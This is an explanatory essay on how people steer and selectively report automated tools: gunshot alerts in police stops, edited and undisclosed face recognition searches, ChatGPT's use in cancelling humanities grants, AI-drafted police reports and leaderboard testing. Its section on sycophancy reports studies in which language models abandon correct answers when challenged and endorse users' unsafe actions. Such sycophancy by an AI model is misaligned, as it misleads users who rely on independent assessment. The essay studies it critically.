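The officer may learn something about the area from the alerts, but they don't help distinguish between the people in it. Suppose 1% of people on most streets carry an illegal gun, and 2% do on a street with frequent alerts. The officer has reason to be more careful on that street, but 98 in 100 people there have no illegal gun. The past alerts apply equally to the man with the heavy pocket and the neighbour walking behind him.

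The number of alerts is also an imperfect measure of gunfire. An area can have frequent alerts only if the city has installed sensors there. The 12 districts with sensors averaged about eight alerts a day each (50,176 in total over 17 months), so an officer in many parts of those districts could truthfully call alerts frequent. An alert also adds to an area's reputation whether or not officers find evidence of a shooting.

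A defence lawyer can check a specific alert by comparing its time and place with the stop and asking whether police found a cartridge case. A reference to "many alerts" has no event number, and the officers in the two cases above did not say how many alerts there had been, how close they were or how recent, so the claim could be true and still be almost impossible to test.

Some of the officers may have felt in greater danger because of the alerts. Others may have decided on the stop for different reasons and mentioned the alerts afterwards to strengthen the report, much as some judges appear to cite risk scores when convenient. The sample can't show which officers did which. Comparing stops on the same streets, with and without mentions of alerts, could help show whether officers cite them mainly when their other reasons are weak. Of the ten stops in the sample, the Inspector General could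 identify only one that led to an arrest. In that case, a man had run from officers and thrown a loaded gun onto a roof.

### Officers who distrust the forecasts

Brayne and Christin did fieldwork in a large police department and a criminal court for *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2020), and found that staff in both resisted predictive tools. Staff dragged their feet over using the tools and obscured the data that went into them. They feared that the tools would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation without removing it. The informal referrals in Los Angeles fit that description well.

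Police in the United Kingdom have shown similar doubts. In a study published in 2021, Ajay Sandhu and Pete Fussey looked at police organisations there that were designing and testing predictive software. Many officers were sceptical because they knew that errors and biases in crime data could affect the forecasts, and a few were reluctant to use the software at all.

These findings are evidence against a simple account of automation bias, in which officers just follow the computer's output, but they don't rule out selective citation. An officer may doubt a score and still mention it when it supports his decision, since a number from an official system is easier to defend to a supervisor than a hunch.

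### Where the programmes stand

The LAPD ended Operation LASER after the Inspector General's 2019 review and stopped using PredPol in spring 2020. The Markup reports that the department said it dropped PredPol because of budget constraints, although the Inspector General had been unable to tell whether the software worked and campaigners had protested against it. Purves and colleagues point out that the LAPD kept the general approach. Its strategic plan for 2019 to 2021 put "enhancing data-driven policing" first on its list of activities for reducing crime.

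Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, scrapped ShotSpotter in 2024, but the city may soon have a similar system. WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (October 2026) reported that the city planned to begin tests in six police districts within two weeks and was considering bids from nine companies, including SoundThinking, for a longer contract.

Homicides in Chicago fell by about 29% in 2025, the first full year without ShotSpotter, and by about 32% in the neighbourhoods that used to have its sensors. This makes it harder to argue that removing the system caused a surge in killings. But violent crime was falling across the city, so the figures do not show whether the system had been helping.

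Chicago voters overwhelmingly supported a return to gunshot detection in a November 2026 referendum, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. A survey described in WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) also found support, but most respondents worried that a new system would lead to more unjustified arrests and send officers to false reports of gunfire. The city meanwhile changed its plans for the pilot program, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. On 18 November the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026).

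## Face recognition matches that police edit, select or leave out

It is rarely clear whether a PredPol forecast led to a particular arrest. A face recognition search may also go unmentioned in court, but its influence is easier to trace because it points police to a particular person.

### From a camera still to a suspect

*State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), a ruling by the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court, describes how a search works. Together with what police do before and after it, the process usually runs as follows:

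1. A detective or analyst takes a still from a video. This is the *probe image*, and they may edit it.
2. Software measures the features of the face and compares them with photos in a database, often of mug shots.
3. The software returns a list of candidates, ranked by a similarity score.
4. An analyst picks one candidate, or none, and passes the name to the detective.
5. The detective looks for confirmation, often by showing a witness the candidate's photo in a line-up.
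6. The detective writes a report or requests a warrant, and decides whether to mention the search.

Police officers' existing beliefs about a case can affect every step except the software's comparison. Those beliefs can guide how officers edit the probe photo, and an analyst who knows about the case may favour a candidate whose criminal record seems to fit it. A detective can also steer a witness towards the suspect or leave the search out of the report.

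Police often call the candidates "matches", which is misleading. Michael King, a biometrics expert, explained why in a brief summarised in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). The software finds similar faces, and police may set the minimum score low so that the list is always full. A search can therefore return ten candidates, all of them wrong, if the culprit's photo is not in the database.

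### Editing the probe

In April 2017 a camera in a New York pharmacy filmed a man apparently stealing beer. His face was pixelated and partly hidden, and a police face recognition search returned no useful candidates. A detective thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so police searched again with photos of Harrelson. They picked one of the new candidates, who they believed was the man in the video, and officers later arrested that person for petty theft.

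The scores on that list measured resemblance to Harrelson. Detectives had decided that the thief looked like Harrelson and that the candidate looked like the thief. Anyone told only that face recognition had produced a possible match would have credited the software with both judgments. The person the detectives arrested may still have been guilty. If the thief did look like Harrelson, the list was more likely than a random one to include the thief.

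New York detectives have also described pasting a model's lips over a suspect's open mouth, replacing closed eyes with open ones from an internet search, and mirroring half a face to make a whole one. In one case they merged photos of two people. Unlike brightening a dark image, which brings out detail the camera recorded, pasting in a mouth adds detail from someone else's face, and the software cannot distinguish the two. An analyst who checks the candidates against the edited probe may also miss the problem, because the probe includes the pasted mouth, so exposing it requires a comparison with the original image.

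Some American police departments have allowed face recognition searches based on an artist's sketch. In a 2013 test, researchers used sketches to search 10,000 photos with commercial software that returned 200 candidates per search. The right person was among the 200 in only 4.1% to 6.7% of searches. A random selection of 200 photos would have included the right person 2% of the time.

The New York detectives presented their techniques openly and were probably trying to make a poor-quality photo usable, without a particular suspect in mind. But each edited version is another attempt at a match, and reporting only the one that worked has the same flaw as reporting one alert from five runs of a detector. New York police made 2,878 arrests following face recognition searches between October 2011 and April 2017, but their figures do not show how many of those searches used an edited photo.

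### What the other candidates would show

The *Miles* case began with a fatal shooting in Jersey City in June 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in street footage as "Fat Daddy" and gave police the man's Instagram username. An officer ran the profile photo through a face recognition system and reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles.

Prosecutors later produced four pages that seem to come from two searches. In one, Miles ranked eighth out of ten. In the other, five different photos of him took the first five places. The first list is weak evidence that the Instagram photo showed Miles and the second is much stronger, but "a positive match" could describe either. Neither list could show that he shot anyone, because the photo used for the search was a profile photo.

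When an analyst passes on only one name from the candidate list, the reader can't see how high that candidate ranked or how close the other scores were. The defence also loses a list of other possible culprits. If the database held several photos of the candidate but only one appeared on the list, the reader should know, because the absence of the others counts against the match.

Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner for the state of Michigan, picked Robert Williams from hundreds of photos after someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Williams was innocent. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her later testimony: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips". When software has already selected hundreds of faces for their similarity to the culprit's, several will probably have a similar beard and lips, so these features are weak evidence unless the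 examiner says how many other candidates had them.

The ranking can also influence the analyst. The Washington Post describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly declare a match for prints at the top of a computer's list. This is automation bias, and it can occur in a search where police have also edited the probe photo.

### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

On 29 January 2023 Laurence Walker told Detroit police that a man had taken his car at gunpoint. Walker had spent hours that day with a woman he had just met, who seemed to know the robber. *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out how the police came to arrest Porcha Woodruff:

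- **30 January to 1 February:** A woman returned Walker's stolen phone to a petrol station. Officer LaShauntia Oliver watched the station's video, thought the woman fitted Walker's description, and requested a face recognition search.
- **2 February:** The search returned 73 candidates. An analyst narrowed them to Woodruff, a second analyst reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. Walker told Oliver that the woman was called "Trinidad". Police also caught a man driving the stolen car. He looked at a picture of the suspected accomplice, called her Trinidad as well, and said they were Facebook friends.
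- **3 February:** Walker picked Woodruff from a photo line-up. The detective who prepared it had used a mug shot that was eight years old.
- **4 February:** Oliver requested an arrest warrant, which a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate went on to approve.
- **16 February:** Officers arrested Woodruff. She was eight months pregnant, and Oliver saw immediately that she could not be the woman in the video.

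Oliver told her superior and the magistrate that they had the wrong person, but said she had no power to ignore a valid warrant. Woodruff got out that evening and went to hospital with contractions. The charges remained until 7 March.

By 4 February an analyst, two reviewers and an eyewitness had agreed on Woodruff, but all four were responding to the same resemblance. Detroit's police say their procedure includes "three independent sign offs", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The reviews would have been more independent if each reviewer had received the original image and all 73 candidates without knowing whom the first analyst had chosen, but the ruling does not say the reviews were done this way.

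Software had put Woodruff in the line-up because she looked like the suspect. Walker said he chose her because he had spent hours with the suspect, and he may have been sincere, although he also suspected that the woman he met had drugged him. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post that police may "trick" a witness in this way without realising it. The software can find someone so similar to the culprit that many people could not tell them apart.

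Suppose, for illustration, that a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time, and that the suspect has a 30% chance of being guilty based on everything known beforehand, including any computer match.

| How an innocent suspect got into the line-up | Chance that the witness picks them | Likelihood ratio of a pick | Chance of guilt after a pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tip unrelated to appearance | 6% | 10 | 81% |
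| A search for similar faces | 40% | 1.5 | 39% |

The name "Trinidad" and the Facebook connection did not come from the software, so police could have used either to check independently whether Woodruff was the suspect. They could also have used the large rose tattoo on her right arm, which did not match the suspect's description.

In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against Oliver. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Levy found the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that Oliver lacked probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal.

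In another case, police steered the witness. Christopher Gatlin became a suspect in an attack on a security guard near St. Louis after a face recognition search using an image of a man whose face was partly covered by a hood and a surgical mask. The Washington Post reports that body-camera footage of the line-up shows the guard, who had a brain injury and remembered very little, discarding Gatlin's photo and pointing to another man. A detective kept asking questions and suggested he picture the two men in a stocking cap. When the guard switched to Gatlin, the detective said "Okay!" and had him sign the photo.

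Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024 after watching the video, and prosecutors dropped the case. If the only officer in the room had been one who did not know which man was the suspect, nobody could have steered the guard this way, just as a double-blind test stops an evaluator from cueing a dog. That precaution would not have protected Woodruff, because she resembled the suspect in her case.

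### "Investigative lead only"

Police departments commonly tell officers to treat a face recognition result only as an investigative lead, which means they may use it to decide whom to investigate but need other evidence before making an arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union of Maryland says that in most of the known wrongful arrests involving face recognition, police received such a warning and made the arrest anyway.

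The rule can also let police leave the search out of the file. Once a witness has picked the candidate, an officer can cite that identification as the reason for the arrest and treat the search as a preliminary step that needs no mention. This is almost the reverse of laundering of discretion, because the court receives a machine's suggestion as a person's recognition. A judge who doesn't know about the search will give the witness's choice the weight it would deserve if an unrelated tip had led police to the suspect.

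Washington Post reporters requested records from more than 100 police departments that had publicly acknowledged using face recognition (*Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, 2024). Thirty provided arrest reports or warrants, covering more than 1,000 investigations over four years. Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. In Louisiana, a detective swore that "a credible source" had pointed to Quran Reid, but the source was face recognition software. Reid then spent six days in jail over purchases in a state he said he had never visited.

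The reporters could check most closely in Miami, where records showed that police ran 2,500 searches in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests. Only 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned about the search. The department said it had used some searches for other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts, but did not say how many. The reporters could not reach everyone, so a few more people may have known.

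Some police departments left face recognition searches out of their reports as a matter of policy. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, attached the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to every search result. The deputy chief said they would disclose the source if someone asked in a criminal case, but a defendant who has never heard of the search is unlikely to ask. A spokeswoman for Pflugerville, Texas, said detectives use many databases and do not normally list them all. Many officers may see it that way, and the records do not show how often they meant to hide anything. After seeing the newspaper's findings, Miami's police said they would train officers to disclose every search in their reports.

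The 2025 investigation checked whether officers had corroborated face recognition matches. Of 40 departments that shared records, 17 gave too little detail to tell. The newspaper found that 15 of the other 23 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime. It appears not to have counted a witness's choice from a line-up as independent evidence. The 15 includes any department that made at least one such arrest, so it does not show what share of arrests lacked independent evidence. Departments with usable records may also differ from the rest.

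### What defendants in New Jersey can find out

Francisco Arteaga became a suspect in a 2019 armed robbery after two face recognition searches. A New Jersey intelligence centre found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the raw footage to New York's police, where a detective made a new still and returned Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees of the shop then picked him from photo line-ups, one after hesitating for more than two minutes.

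Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items, and prosecutors supplied two: the photo the software had matched and the top ten candidates with their scores. The other eleven included the original and edited probes, the software's error rates and source code, and the analyst's report and qualifications. The trial judge refused to make prosecutors hand these over, reasoning that the witnesses had provided the basis for the arrest and the software had merely supplied another photo.

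In June 2023 the appeal judges ordered prosecutors to produce all eleven. They reasoned that the real culprit is missing from a line-up built around a mistaken match, so the reliability of the search affects the reliability of the identification. They did not exclude the identifications, because they found the line-up procedure, though flawed, met the legal standard.

Arteaga gained little from winning, as the title of Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) suggests. New York's police refused to hand over the information, and prosecutors reduced the charges. After four years in jail awaiting trial, Arteaga pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge while maintaining his innocence. He told The Washington Post that he pleaded guilty to get back to his children.

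On 24 June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court set a narrower rule in *Miles*. The justices unanimously refused to treat the thirteen items as an automatic checklist, but required prosecutors to identify the software, its version, the database and the operator. Prosecutors must also disclose how police used the software, including the original probe image, any edited copies and the photos that matched. Defendants can get proprietary material such as source code only if they show a particular need for it.

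The state had argued that the search was irrelevant because the informant's tip would have led police to Miles anyway and prosecutors would not mention the software at trial. The attorney general wanted strict limits on access to the software's inner workings but accepted that police should disclose which image they searched with and what matches they found. That information is easy to produce and would reveal most of the editing and selection described above. Source code would instead help show whether the software itself is sound.

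*In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) interprets the ruling as requiring the state to disclose any use of face recognition. But the justices were deciding a request from a defendant who already knew about the search. The State of New Jersey (2026) told them it had given him the police report, the Instagram photo and the candidate list. Defendants elsewhere often have less information. In January 2025 The Washington Post found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure.

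### Detroit's rules

In June 2024 Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest, paying him $300,000 and accepting some of the most detailed rules on face recognition in American policing. Under *Williams v. City of Detroit* (2024), the agreement filed in federal court in Michigan, police may not request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up. They also need independent, reliable grounds for holding the line-up.

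The officer who runs the line-up must not know which photo shows the suspect, and the line-up may not include a photo that came from the search. The ban on search photos would not have helped Woodruff, since the detective had already used a different photo of her, which still showed the same face. The requirement for independent grounds would have helped, because police would have had to connect her to the robbery before showing Walker her picture.

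The rules also require analysts to disclose in a report the original probe image, every edit to it, and anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light. The report must state when the matched photo was taken and how many other photos of the same person the database holds. Detectives must attach it to any warrant request, so the magistrate learns about the search before deciding. The required contents do not include the other candidates, however, so a magistrate may still see one name without the 72 that an analyst rejected.

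Detroit also agreed to audit cases from February 2017 to August 2023 and notify prosecutors of any arrests or warrants that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

### How often the software is right

Police have good reasons to want face recognition, which can suggest a name when nobody recognises the person in a video. They credit it with helping to solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Federal investigators in that case also collected phone location data and social media posts, and their work led to more than 1,200 convictions. In an Ohio assault case, a list of candidates from Clearview AI, a company that searches billions of online photos, included the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon. But according to Clearview, the first two results showed the attacker, who later pleaded guilty.

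New York's police recorded only five misidentifications among 3,817 possible matches up to April 2017. That is encouraging, but the count includes only errors that someone discovered, and 385 identifications were still pending.

In laboratory tests with clear photos, face recognition software is nearly perfect, although federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. As of January 2025, nobody had independently tested the whole process in the field, with blurry images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches.

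Even a very accurate program can produce lookalikes when the database is large. Suppose it wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 100,000. A search of 250,000 mug shots, about the number in the St. Louis system, would turn up two or three innocent people on average, even if the culprit's photo was not in the database. With one error in a million, about one such search in five would still return at least one innocent person. Better software might also find closer lookalikes, which would make a line-up even less informative.

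The number of known wrongful arrests has continued to rise. The Washington Post counted seven in October 2024 and eight in January 2025, and seven of those eight people were Black. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still counted at least eight in June 2026, but the ACLU of Georgia lists more than a dozen. The ACLU's list includes Angela Lipps, whom US marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, and Beau Burgess, whom police arrested in Orlando, Florida, that August. None of these counts gives an error rate, because most searches go unreported and nobody knows how many innocent people pleaded guilty.

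Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, after face recognition software matched him to a man in a bank's video. The match was correct, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500.

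## Language models asked for the answer the user wants

A language model's user writes the question, chooses what background to include, and can rephrase the question, ask again or argue with the reply if they dislike the answer. People using face recognition or risk scores have less freedom. A detective who dislikes the candidates from a face recognition search has to edit the photo or find another one. A pretrial officer can adjust a risk score only slightly, because the form has the same questions for every defendant and few of them leave room for interpretation.

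She can also ask another company's model. Different models probably share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model, so trying several is more likely to turn up an answer she likes. A language model also gives reasons in fluent prose that she can paste into her report, whereas a risk tool gives a number that she has to explain herself.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the view a user shows. *SyPS* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic if it accepts the user's belief or framing uncritically instead of giving an independent assessment. Users can cue a sycophantic model without realizing it, just as handlers can with dogs.

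Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues then published the first broad tests of AI assistants for this behaviour in 2023. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they checked five assistants for replies that matched the user's views, gave way to the user's claims about facts, or repeated the user's mistakes. They traced the behaviour to training that rewarded agreeable answers over correct ones.

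One test, which *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) still uses, challenges a model's correct answer with "Are you sure?" and gives no evidence that the answer is wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which this challenge made models change their answers 46% of the time, averaged across ten models and seven tasks. Those models are old, so the figure may not hold for current ones, but it can illustrate what happens when a user challenges only the answers she dislikes.

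Suppose a chatbot picks the stronger of two job candidates 80% of the time, and each candidate is equally likely to be the stronger one. Suppose also that it reverses 46% of its answers when challenged, whether they were right or wrong.

| What the sales manager does | Final answer favours her candidate if stronger | Final answer favours her candidate if weaker | Likelihood ratio | Chance that her candidate is stronger, given a favourable answer |
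|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first answer | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Challenges only unwelcome answers | 89% | 57% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Challenges every answer | 52% | 48% | 1.1 | 52% |

In the second row, the manager never says whom she prefers, and she may think she is checking the chatbot's work. The bias comes from her challenging its answer only when it doesn't favour her candidate. Challenging every answer removes that bias, but a model that changes its answer this easily then does little better than a coin flip.

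Users are sometimes right, so one measure of sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Sycophancy is harder to score when the user has expressed an opinion. Another of the paper's measures counts how often a model agrees with the user's opinion, so a model scores as sycophantic even if it would have given the same opinion to anyone.

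*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) has a model judge the same online post twice. The model first evaluates the writer's opinion or behaviour independently, which provides a baseline, and then replies to the post as though the writer had sent it. The study compares the positions the model takes and ignores differences in politeness or warmth. It found that emotional context increases sycophancy.

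*Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites research in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

Measured sycophancy depends heavily on how researchers run the tests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that it changes substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion. The paper also cites a concern that researchers typically use another model to score the replies without checking whether people would agree with the scores. A sycophancy rate from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a particular manager's question.

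### Whether people prefer an adviser who agrees

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that sycophancy can lead people to treat an answer as authoritative, especially when it matches what they already believe. An operator who has cued a model may therefore be the first person its answer misleads. She might also seek out a model that agrees with her, although a November 2026 experiment suggests that people seeking advice don't always want agreement.

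Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values. They then showed each person eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For each dilemma, they used the questionnaire to work out which option the person's values favoured. Three chatbots gave advice:

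- The first recommended the favoured option and appealed to the person's own values.
- The second recommended the favoured option but appealed to a competing value.
- The third recommended the opposite option and appealed to the person's own values.

When asked which of the three chatbots they would want to consult, participants chose the first 31% of the time, the second 29% and the third 40%. Only the first two recommended the favoured option, so participants chose a chatbot that recommended it 60% of the time, less than the 67% expected by chance.

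Participants no longer preferred a dissenting chatbot when they chose chatbots for new tasks without seeing what they would recommend. Compared with the earlier choices, the gap between the first and third chatbots shifted by 12.9 percentage points in favour of the first, although no chatbot was chosen significantly more often than the others. Participants declined to use any chatbot in 12% of choices about which to consult and 38% of choices about which to let act on their behalf.

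These results count against the idea that people simply choose whichever adviser agrees with them. But the participants had not committed to a decision and did not have to justify their choice to anyone else. The researchers inferred from a questionnaire which option they would favour. Someone who is still deciding may welcome a good argument for the other option, but such an argument is of little use to a manager who has already chosen and needs to justify her choice in a memo.

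### The same question in different words

Some American judges have asked language models what ordinary words mean. In a 2024 case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked three models ten times each for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" and published all the answers with his opinion. The answers differed in detail but largely agreed. Publishing them all rules out selective reporting of those runs, but it doesn't show how the models would have answered a different question.

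Purushothama and colleagues found in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025) that language models' conclusions about how a legal text applied to a set of facts agreed only weakly to moderately with people's judgments. Changing the format of the question could also lead a model to a very different conclusion. A lawyer could therefore try several reasonable wordings and give the court the one that helped her client, along with an accurate copy of the answer.

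Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to test whether a recommendation depends on such choices. For a choice between two options, their method has four steps:

1. Ask the original question several times.
2. Reword it without changing the decision, for example by listing the options in the opposite order.
3. Make the situation more specific in reasonable ways.
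4. Extend the question to broader or related situations.

If the recommendation changes in either of the first two steps, they say it has no warrant, meaning a user has no good basis for relying on it. If it changes in the third step, it holds only under some conditions. In the hiring example, the director could ask whether the chatbot still preferred the same candidate after the manager swapped the order of the applications.

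In a test with 100 questions on 22 topics, recommendations that survived more of these steps tended to attract more agreement among people asked independently. This held for all seven models and was statistically significant for six. It suggests that the method measures something useful, but a model can also be consistently wrong. The result depends on the model and on how someone carries out the steps, so an operator could run the whole procedure on several models and report only the most favourable one.

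### Sorting humanities grants with ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) describes what happened in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, using emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

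President Trump had ordered agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as having a low, medium or high connection to DEI and related subjects, or marked it "N/A". Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body in the president's office, then took over the review. One of them, Justin Fox, had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot". He had also sorted grants under headings including "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", which he admitted were subjective.

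Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "N/A". According to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, he submitted 1,162 descriptions from a spreadsheet with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond "factually", begin with yes or no, and explain its answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and acknowledged that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He testified that he wanted "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI.

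ChatGPT answered yes for grants such as these:

- A whaling museum wanted to design an "inclusive" exhibition around a whale skeleton.
- Scholars were preparing an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome. The explanation was that this would contribute to understanding Roman history and law.
- The Boston Symphony Orchestra wanted to digitise old concert broadcasts, which ChatGPT described as "sharing valuable cultural heritage".
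- A historian was studying how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The explanation summarised the project and added "#DEI".

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred which answer the officials wanted and given it. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the wording of the prompt is a simpler explanation. With "at all" in the prompt, even the slightest connection could justify a yes, especially when DEI is not defined. Fox did not tell ChatGPT which answer he preferred, unlike a manager who says she was impressed by the first candidate. Resubmitting the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and without "at all" would show how much the wording mattered.

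Fox made lists for Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, with the answers and explanations in a column labelled "DEI Rationale". McDonald testified that he did not know ChatGPT had been involved. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare grants whose rationale made clear that they had no DEI component. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused.

A yes from ChatGPT was enough to put a grant on the cancellation list, since Cavanaugh testified that nothing related to DEI could be on the list of grants to keep. Getting a no did little to protect a grant, because the officials listed about 1,477 for cancellation and spared only about 40. McMahon counts 1,057 that the government terminated solely because it considered them related to DEI, which leaves about 420 that it cancelled on other or additional grounds. Because so few grants survived, ChatGPT's answers probably did more to supply reasons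 for the cancellations than to determine which grants the officials cancelled.

McMahon notes that the government could not identify any case in which Fox read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Fox was searching for grants to cancel, so he had little reason to correct ChatGPT when it wrongly classified one as DEI, although the pattern looks like automation bias. When lawyers asked him about a film on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, he defended its classification as DEI.

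The people who lost their grants could not have known any of this. The termination letters referred to the agency's priorities and the president's agenda. They carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff had written and sent them. At first, the government gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which revealed the use of AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered a fuller search.

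After ChatGPT's role became public, the government argued in court that the software was responsible for any discrimination between viewpoints. This was an attempt to present the officials' own judgment as the software's. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and rejected the argument because the officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

On 7 May 2026 the judge ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She also held that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants, so a better prompt would not have made the cancellations lawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she ordered the government to rescind the cancellations. The government appealed on 6 July, and the case was still open in late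 August.

### Police reports with two authors

Fox's spreadsheets preserved ChatGPT's answers, so the court could compare them with what the officials did. Some police software has not left a similar record. The ACLU (2024) describes Draft One, a product of the body-camera company Axon. An officer selects a video, and the software transcribes the audio. A language model then turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the officer's voice, and the officer can edit it.

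Because the software drafts the report from the audio, officers can influence the draft by what they say at the scene. If an officer says that a man is reaching for something, that interpretation enters the transcript whether or not the video supports it. Officers have always been able to put their interpretations into reports, but when software writes the draft, a reader may mistake an officer's interpretation for the software's independent account of the recording.

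StateScoop reports that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window in Axon's Draft One, leaving no record of which words the model wrote and which the officer wrote. EFF, an American digital rights group, investigated the product in 2025 and quotes an Axon manager as saying the company did not store the original "by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. If an officer generated several drafts of a report, nobody could later check whether they differed.

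EFF warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could say that "the AI wrote that", which would be hard to disprove without the draft. The missing draft can also hurt an honest officer. If the model invents a detail and the officer overlooks it, he cannot prove that the words were not his, and he could end up in a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a machine's error.

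An officer who signs a report is responsible for it however it was written. Police discarded rough drafts long before language models existed, but officers wrote those drafts themselves, so a false sentence in the final report was the officer's own. With Draft One, a language model writes the first draft, and a court may need to know whether the officer wrote a false sentence or failed to notice one the model generated, because a lie and an oversight call for different responses.

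California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires police to keep this evidence. As AWAttorneys' *SB 524* explains, it applies when AI drafts a report from body-camera or vehicle-camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. The main requirements are:

- The report must disclose that police used AI and name the program.
- The officer must verify the contents and sign the report.
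- The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- It must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on.

Under the text of the law published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a draft also does not count as the officer's statement, so an officer who corrects the model's mistake does not have to answer for having said it. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association welcomed the law in a press release from Senator Arreguín's office, arguing that police narratives often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors.

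A bill analysis from the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial document "produced solely by AI". Comparing it with the signed report shows what changed, but not always whether the officer or the AI changed it. Suppose an officer generates three drafts, prefers the third and signs it without editing. The agency must keep the first, so the differences would look like the officer's edits. The law also requires, at minimum, a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on, but this would not show the extra drafts. An agency could avoid this problem by keeping every draft.

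### Publishing the best of many versions

Developers can also choose among outputs when they advertise their models. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models there and then made only the best one public. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

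If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. If the standard error were 10 points, the top-scoring version would appear about 20 points better than it was.

LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that its policy was public and that any developer could test versions privately. It said it published a score only for the model a developer released, not the highest score from testing. It also objected that the paper's simulations treated the best version's lead as luck when that version might really be better. A Google researcher disputed the paper's count of Gemma 3 versions, saying Google had tested only one before release. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

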